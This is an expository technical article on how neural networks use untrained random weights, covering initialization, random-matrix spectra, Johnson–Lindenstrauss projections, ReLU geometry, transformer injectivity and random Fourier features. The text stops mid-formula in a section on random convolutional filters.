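# Untrained random weights that still do useful computation

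## What untrained weights are and why they might matter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which start as random numbers. Training adjusts them until the function gives useful outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or a plausible next word. Some weights end up far from where they began, others barely move, and researchers sometimes hold part of a network fixed on purpose. Untrained weights are those that still have their random starting values, exactly or very nearly. Most of them still take part in the network's calculations, so anyone who wants to explain a network or make it smaller has to decide what to do about them.

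### Layers, starting values and training

Most weights belong to layers. A layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) $a_{i-1}$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector of constants $b_i$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to each entry of the result:

$$a_i = f(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Each row of $W_i$ holds the weights for one unit's inputs. A common choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If $f$ were linear, a stack of layers would amount to a single matrix. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a small network of this kind to sort images into ten categories. The 3,072 numbers of an image pass through three layers of 512 units each and then through ten output units, one for each category. The category with the largest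 output is the network's answer. Each matrix between two 512-unit layers has 262,144 weights.

The starting values have to differ from one another. If all units in a layer began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would compute the same number and training would change them in the same way. "Initialization" means either the rule for choosing the starting values or the values themselves, and a "draw" is one sample from the rule.

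The rule also has to set the scale of the random weights so that a signal can get through the network. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) worked out this scale for ReLU networks. Take a unit that sums $n$ inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight $w$ with mean zero. The variance of the sum is $n \cdot \mathrm{Var}(w)$ times the mean square of the inputs. ReLU then sets the negative sums to zero, which halves the mean square that reaches the next layer. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by $\tfrac{1}{2} n \mathrm{Var}(w)$, and the signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless this factor is 1. Setting it to 1 gives a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.0625 for a layer with 512 inputs. The earlier rule of Glorot and Bengio ignores the ReLU and gives $\sqrt{1/n}$. He and colleagues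 found that both rules could train a 22-layer network, but at 30 layers only theirs worked, and training with the older rule stalled completely.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. A trained matrix is its initial value plus everything training added, $W = W_0 + \delta W$. In the lazy regime, $\delta W$ stays small compared with $W_0$, and the network mostly recombines the features (the values its units compute) that it had at the start. In feature learning, training changes those features substantially.

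Freezing a matrix means leaving it out of the training updates. Frozen weights still multiply their inputs, and gradients still pass back through them to earlier layers, so other parts of the network can be trained to work with these fixed values.

### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have several kinds of weight, and experimenters often freeze some kinds and train the rest. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One kind of weight, the embedding, is a table with one vector per token. Many models add a second vector for the token's position in the text.

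The embedding vector at each position in a transformer starts a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. In the image classifier above, the signal has to pass through every matrix to reach the output. A transformer layer that does nothing useful may do little harm, because the stream carries the signal past it.

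Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from. At every position, each of these two matrices turns the stream into a short vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. The head averages the vectors produced by the value matrix in those proportions, and the output matrix maps the average back into the stream.

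An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) follows attention. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, and it processes each position separately. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Let $E$ stand for the embedding, $F$ for everything in the attention and MLP layers, and $U$ for the unembedding. Ordinary training minimizes the loss over $E$, $F$ and $U$. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze $F$ at its random initial values, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02 for most matrices, and minimized the loss over $E$ and $U$ alone. They call the result a random transformer.

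### The case for ignoring what looks random

Large random matrices have very predictable statistics. The most useful describe a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. If an $n \times m$ matrix (with $m \le n$) has independent entries of variance $\sigma^2$, its singular values fill a range with edges near $\sigma\sqrt{n}\,(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n})$, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution within it. For a 512 × 512 matrix with entries of variance 1/512, the range runs from 0 to 2. A freshly initialized weight matrix is random, so it follows this law. After training, its singular values can be divided into a bulk, which lies inside the random-matrix range, and outliers, which lie beyond it.

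Thamm and colleagues turned this comparison into a test by treating agreement with random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis" and looking for departures from it. Most of the spectrum of their trained image classifiers agreed with the theory, which suggested to them that those weights "do not contain system specific information".

This is reasonable, because the initial weights are drawn before the network has seen any data and so cannot hold information about the task. Whatever the network has learned must lie in how the weights changed, and where their statistics show no change, the simplest guess is that training changed nothing important. The guess would also be convenient if it held, because those weights could then be ignored. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write that networks are hard to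 reverse engineer partly because many parameters play no part in the computation and may hide the structure of those that do. Engineers who prune networks also want to find weights they can delete, in their case to save computation. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) models the weight matrix as a sum $W = R + S$ of a random part and a structured part. In this model the random part is noise, and one can remove the small singular values without hurting accuracy.

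However, the argument depends on two separate claims. The first is that a matrix that looks random has learned nothing, and the second is that an explanation can leave out a matrix that has learned nothing.

Thamm and colleagues give exceptions to the claim about learning. A network that learns to imitate a randomly weighted network perfectly will have random-looking weights too, even though it learned all of them. They also trained a network in the lazy regime and found a layer whose spectrum had barely changed, yet restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the network's accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. The change in the weights, $\delta W$, was too small to show in the spectrum against the much larger random initial matrix, so they recommend examining $\delta W$ directly in such cases. Their main conclusion covers image classification, and they leave open how far it extends to other problems.

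A random matrix can be left out only if removing it has little effect on the network's output, and randomness alone does not ensure that. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, treat the split into a random part $R$ and a signal as a modelling device. Their guarantee depends on how much $R$ contributes on the inputs that reach the layer, and on how strongly the later layers could amplify that contribution. A training example is certain to stay correctly classified if the right category leads the others by more than twice the resulting change in the outputs. The random-matrix edge can bound that change with high probability, but only under extra assumptions such as independent Gaussian entries. Berlyand and colleagues do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise.

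### Three ways a network can depend on random weights

How much an explanation may leave out depends on which of these is true of the weights in question:

1. *Unused.* The network's function does not depend on the random weights at all. An explanation can skip them.
2. *Any draw.* The network needs random weights there, but a different draw would have served as well if the other parts had trained around it. An explanation has to include what random matrices of that size and scale do in general.
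3. *This draw.* Once training is over, the network needs the particular numbers it has. Nobody can work out its outputs without them.

A network with one hidden layer and a readout (a trained output layer) shows how the possibilities relate. Its output is $y = v \cdot f(Wx)$, where $W$ is a frozen random matrix and training adjusts only the readout weights $v$. Each row of $W$ makes its unit respond to an arbitrary combination of the inputs. Training in effect selects the useful responses by setting each weight $v_i$ according to what unit $i$ responds to.

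If we replace $W$ with a new draw and keep $v$ the same, unit 17 responds to something unrelated, but its response still gets the readout weight that suited the old unit 17. The same is true of every other unit, so the output is wrong almost everywhere. Retraining $v$ on the new matrix restores performance if the hidden layer is wide enough for the task. The same network therefore fits "any draw" before training and "this draw" afterwards. These descriptions are consistent because the first allows the rest of the network to retrain and the second does not.

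In this network $W$ has learned nothing. It keeps its initial values, so $\delta W$ is zero, and its spectrum is that of a random matrix. But removing $W$ would leave the readout with no input.

A test on the singular values of $W$ cannot distinguish a matrix that fits the trained readout from one with the same rows in the wrong order. Suppose that for some input three hidden units have the values 1, 4 and 0, and the trained readout weights are 2, −1 and 0.5. The output is 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. If we reorder the rows of $W$ so that the same three values come out as 4, 0 and 1, the output becomes 8 − 0 + 0.5 = 8.5, even though the matrix has the same entries and exactly the same singular values.

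Finding out which possibility holds requires intervening on the network. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced two ways to do this in a trained network. Re-initialization returns one layer to the values it had before training, and re-randomization gives it new random values drawn by the same rule. In both cases the other layers keep their trained weights, and nothing is retrained. Zhang and colleagues found that some layers tolerate re-initialization but not re-randomization. Such a layer can do without its training but still depends on its original random values. If a layer also tolerates re-randomization, that is evidence that its weights are unused. Deleting the layer is a stricter check, because the network might still need something of about that size in its place. Neither operation can show that any draw would work, because that requires retraining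 the rest of the network around new random weights. Zhong and Andreas did this with ten draws per task, and their random transformers solved four algorithmic tasks consistently across the draws.

### Weights that no gradient reached

Weights can also keep their initial values without being deliberately frozen, because the training data produce no gradient that would change them. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) analyses the simplest case, a single linear layer trained on fewer examples than it has inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 600 examples, there are at least 400 directions in the input space along which no example has any component. The gradient in those directions is zero, so the weights there keep their starting values however long training goes on. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace.

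These weights contribute nothing to the output on the training examples, so any test that uses only training data will find them unused. But a new input usually has some component in the frozen subspace, and the initial weights then add a random amount to the output, which increases the expected error. In Advani and Saxe's formula, the expected error from each frozen direction is the error from not having learned the target plus the variance of the initial weights. Starting from smaller weights reduces this variance. Removing the weights also works. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes a training method that shrinks them away and ends up matching a linear model from which the experimenters had deleted the frozen subspace by hand.

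Language models can also have untrained weights in their embedding tables. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary separately from its training, often using different data, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) explain that if a token never appears, its input vector gets no gradient in models with separate input and output tables. The vector stays at its initial value, or drifts towards zero if training includes weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. When a user types such a token, its vector enters the residual stream like any other, and the model may produce garbled or invented text. Land and Bartolo prompted models to repeat candidate tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. In most of the models they examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary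 was confirmed by this test.

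## How a random matrix passes information on

When a frozen random matrix comes early in a network, later layers receive only the information it passes on. The matrix scrambles the individual coordinates of an input but nearly preserves lengths and distances, so later layers can still use the result.

### Lengths and distances

Take a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a matrix $A$ with $k$ rows, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/k$. Each entry of $Ax$ is a sum of $d$ random terms, and is itself Gaussian with variance $\|x\|^2/k$. The squared length of the output is therefore

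$$\|Ax\|^2 = \|x\|^2 \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i^2$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. Each $g_i^2$ averages 1, so on average the squared length stays the same. A single $g_i^2$ varies widely, but the mean of $k$ of them has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 4.4% for $k = 1{,}024$. Since $Ax - Ay = A(x-y)$, the same holds for the distance between two points.

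The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 extends this from one pair of points to a whole set. In the form given by *The Effectiveness of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform for High Dimensional Optimization With Adversarial Outliers* (2020), any $n$ points can be mapped into $O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)$ dimensions so that every squared distance between them changes by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. A random Gaussian matrix is a simple way to build the mapping.

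The proof rests on how rarely the mean of many squares strays from 1. The probability of a miss larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{k}{2}(\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3)\right)$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The number of pairs grows only as $n^2$, so a $k$ proportional to $\log n$ is enough. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives the bound as

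$$k \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

For 10,000 points the numerator is 36.84. At 10% distortion the denominator is 0.00467, so the points need 7,894 dimensions. At 30% they need about 1,020. The original dimension $d$ does not appear in the formula, so these figures are the same for points with twenty thousand coordinates or twenty million. High precision requires many dimensions, though. For a million points at 1% distortion, scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* returns more than 1.1 million.

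At this $k$ the failure probabilities add up to just under 1, which proves only that some matrices work. Doubling $k$ brings the chance of failure below $1/n^2$, or one in 100 million for 10,000 points. Almost any random matrix will then work, and nobody has to look at the data before drawing it.

Network initialization rules usually set the variance of the weights by the number of inputs rather than outputs. This multiplies all squared distances by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. In *Frozen in Time*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2025) build a forecasting transformer with frozen blocks and state that an $m \times n$ matrix with entries of variance $1/n$ preserves squared length on average. The average is actually $m/n$ times the original squared length, so the statement is true only for square matrices.

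The lemma applies only to points chosen before the matrix is drawn. A square random matrix has some singular values close to 0, so it nearly erases certain directions, and a matrix with fewer rows than columns erases some directions completely. Anyone who has seen the matrix can therefore pick two distant inputs whose outputs almost coincide. Points chosen in advance are very unlikely to differ mainly along those directions.

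### Nearly perpendicular vectors

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their inner product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the inner product is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In 1,024 dimensions this is 1/32, which puts the angle within about two degrees of 90.

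A space of 1,024 dimensions can hold at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular vectors, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The chance that two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have an inner product larger than $t$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. For $d = 1{,}024$ and $t = 0.2$, this bound is about 2.6 in a billion. Ten thousand random vectors form about 50 million pairs, so the chance that any pair has an inner product larger than 0.2 in absolute value is at most 13%.

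This lets us store several vectors as a single sum and later find out which ones are in it. Suppose we add up 10 of the 10,000 vectors and take the inner product of the sum with each vector in the collection. The result is 1 plus interference from the other nine if the vector is in the sum, and interference alone if it isn't. The interference is typically $\sqrt{10}/32$, or about 0.1, in size, so a cut-off at 0.5 sorts nearly all 10,000 correctly. If we add up 100 vectors instead, the interference grows to 0.31 and roughly 500 absent vectors pass the cut-off. The collection can be much larger than the dimension, but the number of vectors in the sum has to stay well below it.

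A transformer's embedding table starts out as a collection of nearly perpendicular random vectors, and its residual stream is a sum of such vectors. Multiplying by another random matrix keeps them nearly perpendicular if the matrix has enough rows. An induction head, an attention circuit that continues repeated text, can therefore copy tokens through a random value matrix if a later trained matrix learns which vector each token becomes. But a random matrix roughly preserves the inner product of two vectors only when it multiplies both. If an attention head's query and key matrices are independent random draws, its score for two given vectors is a random number with mean zero, whether or not the vectors are similar.

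### What the ReLU does to angles

Layers also apply a nonlinearity, and a ReLU changes the geometry in a predictable way. Consider two inputs at an angle $t$ and one unit with Gaussian weights. Only the part of the weight vector that lies in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. The unit is active on both inputs when this direction is within 90 degrees of each of them, which leaves a wedge of angle $\pi - t$. For inputs of unit length and weights of unit variance, integrating the product of the two responses over the wedge gives an average of $[\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t]/2\pi$. The average squared response to either input is 1/2. Dividing one by the other gives the cosine of the new angle $t'$ in a very wide layer:

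$$\cos t' = \frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi}$$

*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) traces this formula to Cho and Saul (2009). For two perpendicular inputs, it gives $\cos t' = 1/\pi$, an angle of 71 degrees after the first layer. Applying the formula again gives 60 degrees after the second layer, then 53 and 47, and about 29 after the tenth. In the limit of infinite width, the angle keeps shrinking, eventually in proportion to one over the depth, and is about 5 degrees after 100 layers. A deep random ReLU network therefore maps all its inputs to nearly the same direction.

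In layers of finite width the collapse is faster because random fluctuations accumulate. Jakub and Nica found that a layer of width $n$ shrinks a small angle by an additional factor of roughly $e^{-1/n}$, which makes the decay exponential in depth. With 256 units per layer, the extra shrinkage is about 11% over 30 layers, so the effect matters mostly when the depth is comparable to the width. Their predictions closely matched simulations of 5,000 random networks of that width. They also trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets, and those with a smaller predicted angle at initialization tended to have lower test accuracy. Each network was trained for a single pass through the data, so the result may partly reflect slow early training. These calculations are for plain stacks of layers, without a transformer's residual stream.

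In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein proved that a sufficiently wide random layer follows the angle map closely for all pairs of inputs from a low-dimensional set at once. They also compared the map with a trained 19-layer classifier, using 30,000 pairs of images. For small angles, the map predicts that each layer shrinks the angle by about 5%, leaving 66% of it after eight layers and 44% after sixteen. The trained network came very close to both figures.

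They drew a larger conclusion as well. According to their theorem on distances, a random layer shrinks the gap between two points more when the angle between them is small. Points of the same class usually have smaller angles between them, so random layers would pull each class together and work as "a universal classification strategy", in the words of their subtitle. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, found a sign error in the derivation. The corrected formula, for weights of variance $1/m$ in a layer of $m$ units, is

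$$\|\rho(Mx) - \rho(My)\|^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-y\|^2 - \|x\|\|y\|\,\psi, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sin t - t\cos t}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the ReLU. Since $\psi$ grows with the angle, it is the widely separated points whose distance shrinks more. Squared distances end up between a quarter and a half of their original values. For two opposite unit vectors the squared distance falls from 4 to 1, while for two neighbouring ones it only halves. The angle theorem survives the correction, but the claim about classification does not. A random layer roughly keeps whatever arrangement the data already had, and makes classes no easier to separate by distance.

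### When a random layer can be inverted

If distances shrink by at most a bounded factor, we should be able to work out a layer's input from its output. Giryes and colleagues guarantee this for inputs of unit length, with a reconstruction error of order $\omega/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of units and $\omega^2$ is roughly the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. As in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the layer has to be wide relative to the complexity of the data, not the number of coordinates.

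Recovering every input exactly is harder. Without a nonlinearity, a square Gaussian matrix allows it, because the matrix is invertible with probability 1. With a ReLU, about half the units output zero on any given input. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 units, that leaves about 256 equations for 512 unknowns, which is too few to determine the input. Many inputs near a typical one therefore produce exactly the same output.

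When a layer has twice as many units as input dimensions, a typical input activates about as many units as there are dimensions. But some input directions activate fewer, and a layer is injective (it never gives two inputs the same output) only if every direction activates at least as many units as there are dimensions. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proved that, with high probability, large Gaussian layers are not injective below about 3.4 units per input dimension. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that there is a sharp threshold, below which the probability of injectivity tends to 0 as the layer grows and above which it tends to 1. The proof puts the threshold between 4 and 7, and numerical evaluation suggests 6.698.

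A designer can achieve the same result with 2 units per input by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose difference is $x$. Random weights need more than three times as many units because their rows aren't chosen to complement one another. Xie's threshold applies to arbitrary real vectors and zero bias, so a narrower random layer can still keep every item in a finite or low-dimensional dataset distinct.

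### Different prompts, different states

A language model has a finite number of possible prompts, because each prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights gives any two different prompts different final vectors at their last token.

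The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so the squared distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, as a curve is within a plane. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. For instance, if the prompts first differ at an early position, one attention head can attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final vector, and the same is true for all pairs together because there are finitely many. The paper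 also shows that any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1 preserves this property.

The theorem requires smooth activations such as GELU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats ReLU models as slightly outside the formal argument. The theorem also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, a caveat repeated in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the result to a model's output probabilities. At 16-bit precision, the theorem cannot hold for all GPT-2 Small prompts. The model's final vector of 768 numbers takes up 12,288 bits, but specifying a full-length prompt of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes nearly 16,000. Some long prompts must therefore share a final vector, though most possible prompts of that length are gibberish that nobody would type.

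Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared 100,000 real prompts in six trained models, about 5 billion pairs per model. Some gaps were small, though. The two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.62 in the last. Von Strauss also found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but rounding them to 4 bits produced a few. The pairs that were hardest to tell apart also got closer together as prompts grew longer. When he trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the separation, adjusted for the overall size of the vectors, showed no systematic drift. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing random weights, and it suggests that the untrained network already kept prompts about as far apart as the trained one.

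The algorithm behind the word "invertible" in the title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper recovers a prompt from the states at all of its positions, not just the last. It tries tokens at the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, then does the same at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The final vector alone also determines the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

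### Information that is present but hard to read

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of invertibility. Transformers are invertible on the restricted set of inputs that language supplies, but not on all real vectors, because their components map some different vectors to the same output. A trained layer placed after a random one needs an inverse that can be found in practice, because the layer has limited size and cannot search the vocabulary.

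*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can contain information that is hard to read out. The experiment used randomly initialized language models, which cannot work out which person in a sentence receives something. The researchers trained a separate function to locate the variables of a simple algorithm for this task in the model's internal states. They then swapped those variables between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With sufficiently flexible nonlinear functions, the output matched the prediction 100% of the time. The random network had kept the information, and the added function could compute the rest. As the models trained, simpler functions became sufficient.

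A linear readout cannot compute anything from the output of a linear random layer that it couldn't compute from the input. A readout $v$ applied to $Wx$ computes $v \cdot Wx = (W^\top v)\cdot x$, which is another linear function of $x$. Suppose $x$ is a string of 20 bits and the task is to tell whether the number of ones is odd. A square random $W$ preserves all the information in the string, but linear functions of the bits are uncorrelated with the answer, so a linear readout does no better on $Wx$ than on $x$. With a nonlinearity after $W$, each unit computes a nonlinear function of the input, and a linear readout can combine these into functions it could not compute before.

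## Random features combined by a trained output layer

The simplest way to use such units is to draw them at random, freeze them, and train only a linear readout. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron worked this way in the late 1950s. Random wiring connected its 400 light sensors to 512 association units, and each unit switched on when the sum of its inputs passed a threshold. Training adjusted only the weights between these units and the output. After a wrong answer, it raised or lowered the weights of the units that were on. If any set of output weights classifies all the training examples correctly, this procedure finds one in a finite number of corrections.

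Whether any output weights can solve a task depends on the random units. Suppose the task is to tell whether exactly one of two sensors is lit. No cut-off on a weighted sum of the two signals can do this. But the random wiring may produce a unit $h_1$ that responds to the first sensor, a unit $h_2$ that responds to the second, and a unit $h_{12}$ that switches on only when both are lit. Then $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_{12}$ is 1 when exactly one sensor is lit and 0 otherwise. A large enough random collection will contain such units by chance.

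### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, worked out how many random units are enough to imitate a kernel machine. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Standard training methods work with the kernel values for all pairs of examples, and half a million examples have 250 billion of these. Rahimi and Recht instead give each input a vector $z(x)$ of $D$ random features, chosen so that $z(x)\cdot z(y)$ is close to $k(x,y)$. One version of the feature is

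$$z_i(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, we draw each entry of $w_i$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sigma$, and $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. Each feature is a hidden unit with a cosine as its nonlinearity, so its values form a wave across the input space. The weights $w_i$ set the wave's direction and frequency, and the offset $b_i$ shifts it. A narrower kernel needs higher-frequency waves because its weights have a larger standard deviation.

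To see why the inner product approximates the kernel, take one pair $(w,b)$ and use the identity for a product of cosines:

$$2\cos(w\cdot x+b)\cos(w\cdot y+b) = \cos(w\cdot(x-y)) + \cos(w\cdot(x+y)+2b)$$

As $b$ varies, the last term runs through two whole cycles, so it averages to zero. In the other term, $w\cdot(x-y)$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with variance $r^2 = \|x-y\|^2$. Expanding its cosine into a power series and averaging each term gives $e^{-r^2/2}$, which is the Gaussian kernel. By Bochner's theorem, the same method works for any continuous kernel that depends only on $x-y$, with $w$ drawn from the kernel's Fourier transform.

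For a small example, take the one-dimensional inputs $x=0$ and $y=1$, whose kernel value is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, and suppose we draw four features:

| $w$ | $b$ | $\cos(b)$ | $\cos(w+b)$ | Twice the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.540 | 0.267 | 0.289 |
| −1.2 | 4.0 | −0.654 | −0.942 | 1.232 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | −0.801 | −0.987 | 1.582 |
| −0.5 | 5.5 | 0.709 | 0.284 | 0.402 |

The average of the last column is 0.876, so the estimate is too high by 0.27. An error of this size is normal for four features. The variance of a single entry in that column is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-k^2)^2$, or 0.70 here, and averaging $D$ independent entries divides the variance by $D$. The typical error is therefore $0.84/\sqrt{D}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many features. It is 0.42 for four features, 0.084 for a hundred and 0.0084 for ten thousand.

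The first $\tfrac12$ in the variance comes from the random shift $b$. Rahimi and Recht's main algorithm avoids it by using both a cosine and a sine for each $w$, with no shift. Sutherland (2015) pointed out in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* that the version with the shift is more widely used but has higher variance for the Gaussian kernel.

With $D$ cosine–sine pairs, the chance that the estimate for a given pair of inputs is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 1,000 pairs, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 1.3%. Rahimi and Recht also proved a bound that holds for all inputs in a bounded region at once, which requires $D$ to grow roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates. These are worst-case bounds. *Error Estimation for Random Fourier Features* (2023) shows how to estimate the actual error, so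 users can choose just enough features.

### Fitting the readout

Ridge regression then finds the readout weights. If each row of a matrix $Z$ holds the features of one training example and $y$ holds the target values, ridge regression chooses the $v$ that minimizes

$$\|Zv - y\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

The output weights are $v = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top y$, so computing them needs no gradient descent and cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With 5,000 features, the matrix to invert has 25 million entries, regardless of the number of examples.

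The penalty $\lambda$ determines which parts of the target the readout fits. Ridge regression reproduces a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ of the target's component along a singular direction of $Z$ with singular value $s$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 99% for $s=10$ and 1% for $s=0.1$. The readout therefore fits patterns that are strong in the features and mostly leaves out weak ones, which could otherwise require very large weights.

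As $D$ grows, the predictions approach those of ridge regression with the exact kernel, which involves no random numbers. To explain a very wide network of this kind, we therefore need to know the distribution of $w$ but not the particular values drawn. The trained $v$ still works only with the values used to fit it. Other nonlinearities give other kernels, such as the average product of two ReLU responses in the previous section.

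Some functions need far fewer features than others. Suppose we can write the target as an average over the random draws, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[\beta(w,b)\cos(w\cdot x+b)]$, where $\beta$ never exceeds $C$ in size. If we draw $D$ features and weight each cosine by its $\beta/D$, the sum equals $f(x)$ on average, with a standard deviation of at most $C/\sqrt{D}$. Rahimi and Recht developed this argument in a 2008 follow-up and extended it to other nonlinearities.

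The constant $C$ measures how well the random draw suits the target. A Gaussian bump of the kernel's width, centred on any point $y$, has $\beta = 2\cos(w\cdot y+b)$ and therefore $C=2$, in any number of dimensions. Sums of a few such bumps are also easy to approximate. But if the target is $\cos(10x)$, the useful frequencies are near 10, and a standard Gaussian exceeds 9 in absolute value only about twice in $10^{19}$ draws. Drawing higher-frequency waves solves this in one dimension. In many dimensions, few of those waves will point in the direction that matters, which is the reason for the lower bounds in the next section.

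Rahimi and Recht tested random features on five standard datasets. On Adult, where the task is to predict people's incomes from 32,000 census records, Fourier features reached an error of 14.9% after 9 seconds of computing. An exact support vector machine (a standard kernel classifier) reached 15.1% after 7 minutes. When the task was to predict computer performance, the errors were 3.6% with Fourier features and 11% with the exact machine. Approximating the same kernel well cannot produce a gap that large, so the methods must have differed in other ways, such as their loss or settings.

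Fourier features did much worse on Forest Cover, a task of classifying forest types from 522,000 examples. Their error was 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine, which took 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht explain that memorizing local detail helps on this task, while smooth waves are better suited to interpolation. Their other type of random feature divides the input space with randomly shifted grids and records which cell an input falls into. It also reached 2.2% error, but took 25 minutes.

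### Random filters on images

In a convolutional network, a convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. A pooling layer then merges neighbouring responses into one number. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) found that a single stage of these two layers, with random filters and a trained linear classifier, recognised 53% of images in Caltech101, a collection of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2%.

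Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, traced part of this result to the architecture. They analysed a unit that applies one filter $f$ at every position in an image patch $x$, squares the responses and adds them up. Any patch is a sum of striped patterns of different orientations and spacings, and convolution multiplies each pattern by a factor that depends on the filter. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, the unit's output is

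$$p(x) \propto \sum_\omega |\hat f(\omega)|^2\,|\hat x(\omega)|^2$$

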